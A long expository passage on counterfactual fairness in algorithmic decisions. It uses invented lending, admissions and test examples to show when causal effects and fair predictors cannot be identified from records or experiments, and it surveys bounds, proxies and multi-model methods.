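| Department | Skill | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | High | 48 | 80% | 18 | 65% |
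| First | Low | 32 | 30% | 2 | 15% |
| First | All | 80 | 60% | 20 | 60% |
| Second | High | 2 | 70% | 32 | 55% |
| Second | Low | 18 | 20% | 48 | 5% |
| Second | All | 20 | 25% | 80 | 25% |

Overall, the university admits 53 percent of men and 32 percent of women. Every woman is 15 percentage points less likely to get in than an equally skilled man applying to the same department. But the women in each department are more skilled than the men, which exactly offsets the effect of discrimination on admission rates. The rates within each department are therefore equal, and the usual analysis would find no discrimination.

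*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* looks for a test that works despite such a hidden cause. It assumes that sex has no hidden cause in common with department choice or admission, and that there is no selection into the data. Suppose also that sex has no direct effect on admission. Each person would then get the same decision from a given department whether they were male or female. The share of men who apply to that department and get in can't exceed the share of all people whom it would admit if they applied. Likewise, the share of women who apply and are turned down can't exceed the share of all people whom it would reject. Everyone falls into one of those two categories, so the two shares of applicants can't add up to more than 1. The same is true with men and women swapped. In symbols, with D for department and Y for the decision, the requirement for every department d is

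$$\sum_{y} \max_{a} P(D = d, Y = y \mid A = a) \le 1.$$

These are Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities. A violation would show that sex has a direct effect. The paper proves that if the inequalities hold, some model without a direct effect fits the data perfectly. But models with a direct effect may fit equally well. For example, the invented university satisfies the inequalities, with a value of 0.8 for both departments, even though it discriminates against every woman.

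The paper applies the test to the six largest departments. With a flat prior over all possible distributions, none of a million samples from the posterior violated the inequalities. The data therefore almost certainly satisfy them, and the paper concludes that these records cannot establish whether the admissions were fair.

The test had little chance of finding discrimination. A violation requires the share of men applying to a department and the share of women applying to it to add up to more than 1, so more than half the applicants of at least one sex must choose that department. That was unlikely with applicants spread over six departments. The paper also gives the range of direct effects compatible with the data if there may be a hidden cause. For the first department of the invented university, the range runs from 56 percentage points against women to 44 points in their favour.

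Only the direct effect of sex on admission is undecided. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap between 44.2 and 34.6 percent is the total effect of sex, whether or not a hidden cause affects both department choice and admission. The admissions were therefore not counterfactually fair in the original sense, which counts every path from sex as unfair. Selection could change that conclusion, since the records include only people who applied to Berkeley, but according to the paper, the direct effect would still be undecidable after allowing for selection.

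## Why more data cannot settle the question

The lender who corrected income for disability knew that the slope between the two was −0.6, but not how much of it was due to disability and how much to childhood poverty. More data would have reduced the standard error of the slope, from about 0.008 with 10,000 applicants to about 0.0008 with a million, but it wouldn't have separated the effect of disability from that of poverty.

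No amount of data can answer a question if two causal models fit the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data but give different answers. The answer is then not identifiable, as Shpitser and Pearl (2012) explain in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. A larger sample doesn't help, because every record comes from the same distribution under both models. Changing the method of analysis doesn't help either, since any method receives the same input whichever model is true and so gives the same output, which is wrong under at least one of them.

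"Data" can mean records of what happened or the results of experiments. The linear proof below concerns records, and the binary proof also covers experimental results.

### Any effect fits the records

Suppose the lender knows that the severity of a disability, A, may affect income, X, and that income doesn't affect disability. Both are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.6. Pick any number α for the effect of disability on income, and let C be a hidden common cause with a variance of 1:

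$$A = C, \qquad X = \alpha A - (0.6 + \alpha)C + e_X, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_X) = 0.64.$$

In the records, A always equals C, so the terms containing α cancel and X = −0.6A + e_X. The lender therefore sees the same joint distribution whatever α is. But if someone's disability had been different, C would have stayed the same, and their income would have changed by α for each unit of A.

A hidden cause that completely determines disability is unrealistic, but a weaker one also leaves α undetermined. If C accounts for a quarter of the variance in disability, as childhood poverty did in the earlier example, any α between about −1.06 and −0.14 fits the records.

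Here is what some values of α imply for the applicant with A = 1 and X = −1:

| Effect of disability, α | Spurious part of the slope | Income had A been 0 | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | X + A |
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | X + 0.6A |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | X + 0.2A |
| 0 | −0.6 | −1 | X |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | −1.5 | X − 0.5A |

The lender has to choose a score without knowing which row is true. Let the score be λX + μA. Raising A by 1 changes X by α, so it changes the score by λα + μ. The score is fair only if

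$$\lambda\alpha + \mu = 0.$$

If this must hold for both α = −0.6 and α = −0.2, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4λ = 0. Then λ = 0 and therefore μ = 0, so only a constant is fair under both values of α.

A more complicated formula wouldn't help. On a graph with A on one axis and X on the other, changing A moves an applicant along a line of slope α, and a fair score must stay the same along that line. If two slopes are possible, the score must stay the same along lines of both slopes. A line of one slope followed by a line of the other connects any two applicants, so all applicants must get the same score.

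The proof needs only two possible values of α, however close together. If the lender learned that α was between −0.21 and −0.20, a constant would still be the only score certain to be exactly fair. But the score X + 0.2A would change by at most 0.01 for each unit of A, which few people would worry about. The proof rules out a guarantee of exact fairness, but how unfair a score might be depends on the width of the range of possible effects.

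A hidden common cause can even hide an effect so completely that the records show no association. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, give an example with a hidden coin flip U. Suppose A copies U, and X is 1 if A differs from U and 0 otherwise. X is then 0 in every record. The records would look the same if X were fixed at 0 regardless of A. But in this example, changing anyone's A while U stays the same would change their X to 1.

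Assigning A at random would distinguish these cases because it breaks A's link with the hidden cause. In the lender's linear model, the average difference in X would then give α. Shpitser and Pearl note that experiments can answer every counterfactual question in linear models. But nobody can assign disabilities at random, and without linearity, even every possible experiment may not be enough to answer these questions.

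### Every experiment looks the same

Let A be 1 for people with a disability and 0 for everyone else, and let X be 1 for people who pass a test and 0 for people who fail. A and a background factor U are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Here are two models of the test:

- In the no-effect model, X = U.
- In the reversal model, X is 1 if A differs from U and 0 if they are the same.

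| A | U | X, no-effect model | X had A been different | X, reversal model | X had A been different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of A and X makes up a quarter of the records, and half the people pass whether an experimenter sets A to 0 or to 1. If the experimenter sets X instead, A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting both leaves nothing to observe. Neither model has a hidden confounder, since U affects only X. Yet changing A changes nobody's test result in the no-effect model and everybody's in the reversal model.

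*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives almost the same example of a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would certainly have survived without the treatment. No trial could show which model is true, because in both models half of treated patients and half of untreated patients survive.

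Now let f(A, X) be the prediction for each combination of A and X. The no-effect model makes a predictor fair only if

$$f(0,0) = f(1,0) \quad\text{and}\quad f(0,1) = f(1,1).$$

The reversal model makes it fair only if

$$f(0,0) = f(1,1) \quad\text{and}\quad f(0,1) = f(1,0).$$

Together these equations make all four predictions equal, so only a constant predictor is fair in both. The same is true of a predictor that involves chance, because the equations still apply when f is the probability of a favourable prediction.

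Each model has its own useful fair predictor. In the no-effect model, it is the test result, X. In the reversal model, it is whether A differs from X, which recovers U. But if the other model is the true one, either predictor would have given every person a different prediction had their A been different.

Recording the outcome as well doesn't help. Suppose people repay a loan if and only if they pass the test, so that Y = X in both models. The two models still predict the same records and the same results for every experiment. A lender who used X would predict every repayment correctly. To guarantee fairness in this example, the lender would have to make the same prediction for everyone, which would be right only half the time.

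Someone might object that A has no effect at all in the no-effect model. Anyone who knew that the disability affected test results could reject that model and keep the other. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give a pair of models that avoids this objection. U now takes three equally likely values, and A affects X in both models:

| U | Mixed model: X if A = 0 | Mixed model: X if A = 1 | Harm-only model: X if A = 0 | Harm-only model: X if A = 1 |
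|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, a trial would show that the disability lowers the pass rate from two thirds (A = 0) to one third (A = 1). In the mixed model, the disability changes everyone's result, helping one third of people and harming two thirds. In the harm-only model, it harms one third and makes no difference to the rest.

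Again, only a constant predictor is fair in both models. Fairness in the mixed model requires f(0,0) = f(1,1) and f(0,1) = f(1,0). In the harm-only model, people who fail without the disability would also fail with it, so fairness there requires f(0,0) = f(1,0). All four predictions must therefore be equal.

### Questions about groups and questions about people

A trial can establish how many people pass when A is 0 and how many pass when A is 1. Counterfactual fairness also depends on how the two results are paired within each person, because it uses the person's actual X as evidence. Shpitser and Pearl explain that experiments give a separate distribution for each possible world, and that these don't determine the joint distribution across worlds. If A directly affects X, even every possible experiment can't in general determine the probability that a person has one value of X and would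 have had another if A had been different.

Experiments can answer more questions about groups. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug that doctors give to 29 percent of patients. If everyone took it, 25 percent of patients would survive. In the records, 21.5 percent of all patients took the drug and survived. The remaining 3.5 percent must be people who didn't take it but would have survived if they had. Since 71 percent of patients didn't take the drug, about 4.9 percent of them (3.5/71) would have survived if they had taken it.

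This calculation needs only records and a trial, but it doesn't show who the 3.5 percent are. In the full model, the drug would have saved 2.2 percent of the untreated patients who died, and 10.8 percent of the untreated patients who survived would also have survived with the drug. But the records of who took the drug and who survived, together with the trial results, are also consistent with the whole 3.5 percent being among the untreated patients who survived. In that case, the drug would have saved none of the untreated patients who died, and 15.4 percent of those who survived, rather than 10.8 percent, would also have survived with the drug.

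The 4.9 percent corresponds to how disabled applicants as a group would have done without their disabilities. Counterfactual fairness takes each person's actual result into account, so it is like asking about the untreated patients who died. The subtraction works for any attribute with two values, but Shpitser and Pearl note that with more values, experiments answer the group question only if the causal graph has a suitable structure.

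Without a trial, even questions about groups can be unanswerable. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that records determine the answer if there are no hidden common causes, or if the only ones link A to variables that A doesn't affect. Records can't determine it when hidden causes also link A to the outcome and to the variables between them. Fawkes (2025), in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that selection also leaves most of the relevant causal effects unidentified from observational data alone.

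### A general test

Shpitser and Pearl also provide a method that works on any causal graph without loops. It uses one copy of the graph for the actual world and one for each imagined world, with the same background factors in every copy. If a variable must have the same value in two worlds, the method merges its copies. An algorithm then either expresses the counterfactual probability in terms of experimental results or fails. They prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that whenever it fails, there are two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the counterfactual probability.

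The algorithm fails when hidden factors connect two variables that share a direct cause, and that cause has a different value for each. Counterfactual fairness creates this conflict whenever the protected attribute A directly affects a recorded feature, because the actual feature and its counterfactual copy share a background factor but have different values of A. If A can't affect a feature, the two copies merge and the conflict disappears.

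Plečko and Bareinboim apply this reasoning to counterfactual fairness and prove that the measures behind it are not identifiable from records, even if the whole causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes. They question whether anyone could use the criterion to detect bias in practice. Even a complete graph shows only which variables affect which, not how a particular person would respond.

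### Path-specific effects

Path-specific fairness can run into the same problem, even when we want only a population average. Avin and colleagues show this with a model in which the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors prescribe antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through painkillers.

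To learn how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it, researchers need to know each patient's pneumonia status both with and without AZT. They need the status with AZT because pneumonia affects survival directly, and the status without AZT because it determines the antibiotics. No experiment reveals both for the same patient. Researchers can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so they need only the headaches each patient would have had without AZT.

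Avin and colleagues call a variable such as pneumonia a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story, because it has to take one value along one path and a different value along another. They prove that if there is a recanting witness, the effect cannot be identified even from every possible experiment. If there isn't one, and there are no hidden common causes, experiments determine the effect. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) later gave a complete algorithm for identifying counterfactuals of this kind, which can combine records with whatever experiments are available.

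In university admissions, for example, sex might affect which subjects people study at school, and those subjects might affect admission both directly and through an entrance exam. If the path through the exam counts as fair but the direct use of school subjects counts as unfair, school subjects are a recanting witness, because separating the two paths requires knowing what the same applicant would have studied as a man and as a woman. The usual question about Berkeley is how sex affects admission when department choice stays as it was. That involves no recanting witness, because only one department is needed for each applicant.

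The difficulty again does not arise in linear models, because one can work out the effect along each path without knowing how the same person would respond in two worlds.

### How common the problem is

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that the problem in these examples is typical and does not depend on their coin flips or cancelling terms. If someone picks a causal model at random, using any smooth distribution over models whose variables have finitely many values, the probability that experiments on it would answer every counterfactual question is zero. The probability that records would answer every question about interventions is also zero.

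In some cases, experiments can settle the counterfactuals. If a coin flip decides A and X copies A, experiments will show that X always matches whatever value A is given. Every model that fits those results gives the same counterfactuals, so we know that changing anyone's A would change their X. But if X copied A for all but a few people, experiments would generally not settle the counterfactuals.

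The theorem implies that experiments leave at least one counterfactual question open, but not that they leave every question open, or that the possible answers differ by much. Bareinboim and colleagues prove it by changing a model very slightly. In one example, the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure rises by only 0.005. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the question of counterfactual fairness is unanswerable, let alone that a predictor might be badly unfair, but the binary proof shows both.

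### What exactly is impossible

Let W be the recorded features known not to descend from A, and let X be the others, which A may affect in some unknown way. Suppose every value of W occurs together with every value of A. Then no predictor that uses A or X in addition to W is guaranteed to be fair under every model that fits the data.

A model with no hidden confounder can fit the records perfectly. In this model, each person has a separate potential X for each value of A, drawn independently from the distribution of X among people with that value of A and the same W. The person's actual A determines which potential X becomes their actual X.

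In this model, changing someone's A replaces their X with a new draw unrelated to the original. A fair predictor must give each person the same distribution of predictions they would have had with a different A. That distribution is therefore the same for everyone with the same actual A and W, so the predictor can't depend on X. It can't depend on A either, because changing A would then change the prediction. The predictor can therefore use only W. If W contains no features, it must be a constant, possibly with some randomness unrelated to the applicant.

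The same trouble arises in less extreme, arguably more realistic models, where the income a person would have had if they had not become disabled is related to their actual income. When Silva considered potential scores with a correlation of r, the predictor was fair only if r was exactly 1. Neither records nor a trial that gives each person one value of A can show what r is.

A designer can't establish from the data and the causal graph alone that a corrected score is fair. The score may well be fair, and it will be if the designer happens to have the right causal model. Further assumptions, such as additive noise, can single out one answer. Without them, one can often calculate bounds on the answer, as in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025).

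The impossibility also does not apply to every weaker requirement. In both the no-effect model and the reversal model, the pass rate is one half whichever value an experimenter gives to A. The test result therefore meets the requirement that A have no total effect on average. A trial could confirm this, but it couldn't confirm that the result was fair to any particular person.

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 against using counterfactuals because they can't be tested directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that we have to analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable, and can then ask what extra assumptions would make the others testable. They say that no counterfactual is merely metaphysical if linearity is justified. They are right about the mathematics, but a linear trend in the data isn't enough to justify linearity here. Records could show that average income falls steadily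 with the severity of disability, but not that each person's income would fall at that rate.

Features in W remain safe to use because Kusner and colleagues' lemma holds however many hidden causes a feature shares with A. A lender that had recorded childhood poverty could use it without knowing how strongly it affected disability or income, or what else affected all three.

The lender has to know that the features belong in W, and often can't tell this from the records. Dates can help, but a column labelled "income before disability" may include earnings from years when an undiagnosed illness was already limiting someone's work. If that illness counts as part of the disability, the column doesn't belong in W.

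## Assumptions that restore a single answer

A lender who wants to correct income for disability, rather than ignore income, has to make an assumption, because the records leave two questions open. The first is how much of the association between disability and income is an effect of disability. The second is how a particular applicant's income would have changed if their disability status had been different, which even a randomised trial can't show. Most assumptions that researchers use settle only one of these questions.

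### Recording the common causes

The most familiar assumption is that the records include every common cause of the protected attribute, A, and the features. Suppose childhood poverty, C, is the only common cause of disability and of having a steady job, X, and the lender has recorded it. Among people with the same C, those with and without a disability are then comparable, and the adjustment formula gives the result of an intervention on A:

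$$P(X = x \mid do(A = a)) = \sum_c P(X = x \mid A = a, C = c)\, P(C = c).$$

The formula takes the distribution of X among people with A = a at each level of C, and weights it by how common that level is in the whole population. Here are invented figures for 1,000 people:

| | Disabled people | With a steady job | Other people | With a steady job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up poor | 200 | 50% | 300 | 60% |
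| Did not grow up poor | 50 | 80% | 450 | 90% |
| All | 250 | 56% | 750 | 78% |

Disabled people are 22 percentage points less likely to have a steady job. Half the population grew up poor, so if everyone were disabled, the share with a steady job would be 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65 percent. If nobody were, it would be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75 percent. Disability therefore lowers the share by 10 points, and the other 12 points are a spurious association.

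Evidence can show that a list of common causes is incomplete, but it can't prove that the list is complete. Suppose people who became disabled at 40 had already earned less at 20 than others who grew up equally poor. The disability can't have lowered their earlier income, so either low income contributes to disability or the two share another cause. In both cases, adjusting for childhood poverty isn't enough. Kusner and colleagues similarly regard causal models as provisional, because someone may later measure a previously hidden variable and find that it contradicts the model.

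*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses the example of reoffending scores, where birthplace is the recorded common cause of race and the score. If parents' wealth is also a common cause, adjusting for birthplace alone leaves some of the spurious association. Adjusting for too many variables also causes errors. For example, disability affects occupation, so a lender who adjusted for occupation would remove some of the effect of disability they wanted to measure.

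The formula also works only if every level of C includes people with and without a disability. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025), which studies racial differences in intensive care outcomes, checks how much its results depend on this kind of overlap.

Even with a complete list, the formula describes only groups. Suppose a disabled applicant grew up poor and has no steady job. Among people who grew up poor, 50 percent of those with a disability have a steady job, compared with 60 percent of those without one. These rates don't determine whether this applicant would have had a steady job without the disability. But if we assume that disability never helps anyone get a job, everyone who has a job despite a disability would also have had one without it. The extra 10 points must then come from the 50 percent who have no job, so the probability that this applicant would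 have had a job without the disability is 10/50, or 20 percent.

### Keeping each person's rank

The assumption that disability never helps is rank preservation for a yes-or-no outcome. In *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) define rank preservation as the assumption that a person's actual and counterfactual outcomes have the same rank in their respective distributions. Matching ranks between the groups, here among people with the same C, then gives the counterfactual, as in Fernandes Machado and colleagues' method.

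Additive noise models are a special case, in which changing A shifts the income of everyone with the same C by the same amount.

Suppose income is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people without a disability, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for people with one. A disabled applicant with an income of −0.5 is one standard deviation above their group's mean. If they would hold the same rank among people without a disability, their counterfactual income is 1. Shifting everyone by the difference in means would give 0.5 instead, but the groups' different standard deviations rule out this additive model, because adding a constant doesn't change the spread. Income distributions alone can't rule out rank preservation, because ranks can be matched between any two continuous distributions.

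Rank preservation excludes models in which people change places. Let U be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of A. Suppose test scores are uniform between 0 and 1 for people without a disability, and between −1 and 0 for people with one. Two models fit:

| Model | X if A = 0 | X if A = 1 | Someone with A = 1 and X = −0.2, had A been 0 | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | U | U − 1 | 0.8 | X + A |
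| Reflection | U | −U | 0.2 | X without its sign |

In both models, U is independent of A, and anyone who knows A and X can calculate U exactly. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) uses a counterexample of this kind to show that these two properties don't determine the counterfactual. The paper proves that the counterfactual is unique if X also rises with U at every value of A, or falls with U at every value. The shift model meets this condition. The reflection model doesn't, because X rises with U when A is 0 and falls when A is 1, so the people who score highest without a disability would score lowest if they had one.

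That extreme is implausible, but smaller changes of rank are plausible. A back injury may cost a builder most of their income and an accountant very little, so a builder who earned more than the accountant could end up earning less. Some people acquire a disability during their working lives, so researchers can compare their ranks before and after. This comparison is useful evidence, though other things change over the same years, and no comparable evidence exists for race.

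For yes-or-no features, rank preservation can leave only one possible counterfactual model and still allow no useful fair predictor. In the test example, it rules out the mixed model, in which the disability helped a third of people, and leaves the harm-only model. An auditor could then calculate exactly how unfair a predictor was. But some people who fail with the disability would have passed without it, others would have failed anyway, and the result doesn't show which are which. A predictor that uses only A and the result must treat them all alike, so it can be fair to everybody only if it is constant.

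With several features, researchers need more than a ranking. The proof in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) covers a single numerical variable, and Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it isn't clear how to extend the condition to several. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes restrictions that would give a single answer for several features. Whoever chooses a restriction has to justify it, as with grades and test scores, where the order of the ranking changed the verdict.

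#### Why ranks don't remove confounding

Rank preservation can hold and still give the wrong answer if A and the feature share a hidden cause. In the earlier model, childhood poverty affects both disability (A) and income. Each unit of disability lowers everyone's income by 0.2, so everyone would keep their rank if an intervention gave them all the same new value of A.

But a lender with no record of poverty can compare applicants only with people who actually have each value of A. The applicant with A = 1 and X = −1 is half a standard deviation below the average for people with A = 1. The income with the same rank among people with A = 0 is −0.4, the same wrong figure that residual correction gave. If the lender had recorded poverty, matching ranks among people with the same C would have given the correct figure, −0.8.

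Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also prove a result that allows for a hidden common cause if the records include an instrument. An instrument is a variable that influences A, affects the feature only through A, and is independent of the feature's background factors. It must influence A strongly and have at least as many possible values as A. For disability, the instrument could be whether a person's town received a contaminated medicine, if chance determined which towns did, but it's hard to think of one for race.

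### Methods that start from a finished model

*FairPFN* (2025) notes that the original framework for counterfactual fairness requires comprehensive knowledge of the causal model. Much recent work still requires this knowledge and focuses on what to do once the model is available.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, for example, adapts conformal prediction, which replaces a single prediction with a set of plausible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. An ordinary method scores how badly each possible outcome fits the person's features and keeps the outcomes whose scores are below a threshold. The fair version calculates this score for both the actual person and their counterfactual version, then combines the two scores by taking the mean, maximum or minimum. The pair of versions would be the same whichever value of A the person had,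 so the set would be the same too.

The paper assumes that U is independent of A and that A and X determine U. The shift and reflection models both satisfy these assumptions, so the user has to choose between them. Suppose the user chooses the shift model but the reflection model is true. If a disabled person scored −0.2, the method pairs that score with a counterfactual score of 0.8. Without the disability, the same person would have scored 0.2, which the method would have paired with −0.8. Because these pairs differ, the method can produce different sets for the same person with and without the disability.

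In the paper's experiment on law students, changing race changed the ordinary prediction sets by an average of 0.405, on a scale from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. The fair method reduced this difference to 0 but increased the average interval length from 2.85 to 3.11. However, the experiment used the same causal model, fitted to the student records, both to build the fair sets and to test them.

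They also added random noise to the background factors U, and the difference was then only 0.029 for the version that uses the mean. This shows that the method tolerates small errors in U, but it doesn't test what happens if an arrow is backwards or if race and test scores share a hidden cause. Checking coverage wouldn't reveal such a mistake either, because the sets contain the true outcome with the promised probability for any scoring rule fixed in advance, including one based on a false causal model.

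*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* likewise treats its formula for a student's ability as known and leaves the estimation to other work. It proves that its predictor's unfairness falls at a rate of about n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, so eight times as much data roughly halves the guaranteed upper limit on unfairness. If the formula for ability is wrong, the guarantee applies to the wrong quantity, however large the sample.

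### Proxies for a hidden cause

A lender who can't record childhood poverty might have proxies for it. Proximal causal inference uses two kinds of proxy to work out the effect of A. According to *ProximalFM* (2026), both kinds carry information about the hidden cause, but one may also be directly related to A, and the other may directly affect the outcome.

Let H measure how damp someone's childhood home was, and F how often they had free school meals. Damp may contribute to disability, but it must not affect income except through disability. Free school meals may affect income, but neither disability nor damp may affect who gets them. Any other association between the proxies and these variables must come from poverty.

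Suppose H and F each equal C plus an independent error with a variance of 1, and the other equations are as before:

$$A = 0.5C + e_A, \qquad X = -0.2A - 0.8C + e_X.$$

The lender runs two regressions on A and H, which give

$$\hat{F} = 0.286A + 0.429H, \qquad \hat{X} = -0.429A - 0.343H.$$

Among people with the same A, damp predicts both school meals and income only because it indicates poverty. The ratio of its two coefficients, −0.343/0.429 = −0.8, is therefore the change in income per unit of poverty, with poverty measured on the scale of F. Poverty accounts for −0.8 × 0.286 = −0.229 of the coefficient on A in the second regression. Subtracting this from −0.429 leaves −0.2, the true effect of disability.

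Adding both proxies to a regression of income on disability would give −0.36, because the proxies measure poverty with error. The two-step calculation corrects for that error, but its answer depends heavily on the conditions. If damp also lowered income directly by 0.1 per unit, perhaps because children missed school, the answer would be −0.13. A lender with a third proxy could repeat the calculation with different pairs, and if the answers disagreed, the lender would know that at least one proxy violates the conditions.

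The method also fails if the proxies are too weak. If damp had been only weakly related to poverty, the lender would have been dividing by a number close to zero, and small errors in the data would have caused large errors in the answer. Without linear equations, the proxies must distinguish all the levels of the hidden cause, so a yes-or-no proxy isn't enough for a cause with three levels.

Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, says these calculations become especially hard with many proxies. The usual alternative is to infer a latent variable from the proxies and treat it as the hidden cause, which leaves bias if the inferred variable doesn't match the real cause. Jung's method instead learns a summary of the recorded variables that makes the groups comparable, and it doesn't require deciding which proxy plays which role.

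*A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) reports that applied researchers seldom use proxy methods, even though hospitals routinely record suitable proxies such as vital signs. Two papers from 2026 do apply them to questions close to fairness:

- Zhang, Shan and Li (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, study how far discrimination explains racial disparities in life satisfaction. Their proxies stand in for unrecorded effects of race that influence both discrimination and satisfaction.
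- *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) allows a hidden cause to affect A, the outcome and everything between them. In its example of preterm birth, this could be exposure to violence and racism that medical studies don't record.

Both papers estimate average effects along causal paths and don't build a predictor that is fair to each person. The second also handles recanting witnesses, such as pneumonia in the AZT example. To do so, it assumes that once the hidden cause is fixed, what would happen in one world is independent of what would happen in the other, an assumption no experiment could confirm.

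In *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) add an unobserved cause of the protected attribute to the causal graph, then infer it from the same records. The term "auxiliary variables" may suggest proxies, but this variable contains no new measurement of childhood poverty or anything else. Models with a different hidden cause could fit those records just as well.

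### Experiments with names

A researcher can send employers identical CVs with randomly chosen names. Kusner and colleagues count this as an intervention on perceived race. Because the names are random, they don't depend on the applicant's qualifications, so hidden common causes don't matter.

Suppose that in an experiment, employers invite 12 percent of applicants with typically white names to interview, and 8 percent of those with typically Black names. The 4-point difference is the average effect of the name at this stage of hiring, for CVs and employers like those in the experiment. To attribute it to perceived race, the researcher must assume the names don't also suggest something else, such as social class. Asking people what they infer from each name could provide evidence against that assumption.

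An experiment of this kind could have measured the direct effect that we cannot determine from Berkeley's admissions records. If the university had randomly changed the sex shown on applications, technical skills could not have explained a difference in admission rates within a department.

The experiment holds the CV fixed, so it leaves out any effect of race on schooling, earlier jobs or anything else on the CV. Like other trials, it also can't show which applicants the name affected.

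If a computer program makes the decision, a researcher can run each CV through it twice, changing only A, and see which decisions change. But this doesn't test counterfactual fairness. In the red car example, the unfair predictor based only on colour would pass, and the fair one would fail.

### Fairness under several models

Instead of defending one causal model, a designer can list several plausible ones and limit the unfairness under each. Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide*, proposed this in 2017. They recognised that requiring exact fairness under more and more models eventually leaves only constant predictors, so they allowed a small change, ε. If model j gives a single counterfactual for each person, a predictor f must satisfy

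$$\left|f(x^{j}_{a}, a) - f(x^{j}_{a'}, a')\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every person and every other value a′. Here x with the subscript a′ stands for the features that the person would have had under model j if A had been a′. If a model gives a distribution of counterfactuals, the change must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Training minimises the predictor's prediction error plus a penalty for every change larger than ε, summed over all the models. It uses the smallest penalty that satisfies the constraint. The models are needed only during training, so the finished predictor can run on ordinary features.

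For the lender, suppose the two candidate effects of disability on income are −0.6 and −0.2, and the score may change by at most 0.1 for each unit of disability. The score 0.5X + 0.2A meets this limit, since it changes by −0.1 under the first model and 0.1 under the second. But this score gives income only half its original weight, which matters if the score has to be combined with other information to predict defaults.

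Russell and colleagues considered giving each model a probability and averaging the fair predictors, but rejected this because the average can be unfair under every model. In the lender's example, X + 0.6A is fair under the first model and X + 0.2A under the second, but their average, X + 0.4A, changes by 0.2 for each unit of disability under both.

They tested their method on law students and on the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute and two models for each dataset. One law school model had additive errors, and the other had a latent variable for knowledge. The two COMPAS models differed in whether criminal records and the type of crime directly affect the COMPAS score. On the law school data, the error rose steadily as ε decreased. On COMPAS, even with a small δ, the predictors were considerably more accurate than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of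 an unfair predictor as ε grew.

These results have a weaker guarantee than the definition suggests. The experimenters accepted a predictor if it met the constraint for 95 percent of people, and some of their COMPAS results use δ = 0.5, which lets the change exceed ε half the time.

The method also can't guarantee that a score stays within its limit if the true model isn't on the list. The score 0.5X + 0.2A stays within its limit for any effect between −0.6 and −0.2, because the change in a linear score varies steadily with the effect. If disability had no effect on income, the score would change by 0.2, twice the limit. If the effect were 0.5, which also fits the records if a strong enough hidden cause exists, the score would change by 0.45.

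Adding more causal models helps only if they cover the relevant disagreements, such as whether a hidden common cause exists. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) combines experts' models by a form of voting, but requires them all to contain the same variables, including the unobserved ones, so experts who disagree about whether a hidden cause exists would first have to extend the method. The COMPAS audit in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* used hundreds of graphs, but none had a hidden common cause. In all four models in Russell and colleagues' experiments, the latent variables are independent of race, so a predictor could be fair under all four and still be unfair if race and test scores share a hidden cause.

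## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the answer is not unique

A lender who doesn't want to assume rank preservation, or that the records include every common cause, can still learn something about fairness. One option is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest answers that fit the data and the causal graph. Another is sensitivity analysis, which assumes a strength for the hidden confounding and calculates how the answer changes as that strength grows. Bounds need fewer assumptions but are often too wide to show whether a decision is fair. Sensitivity analysis can give narrower ranges, but someone has to justify the assumed strength.

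Su and colleagues' bounds allowed for arrows of unknown direction. The bounds below are needed even when every arrow is known.

### A bound for one applicant

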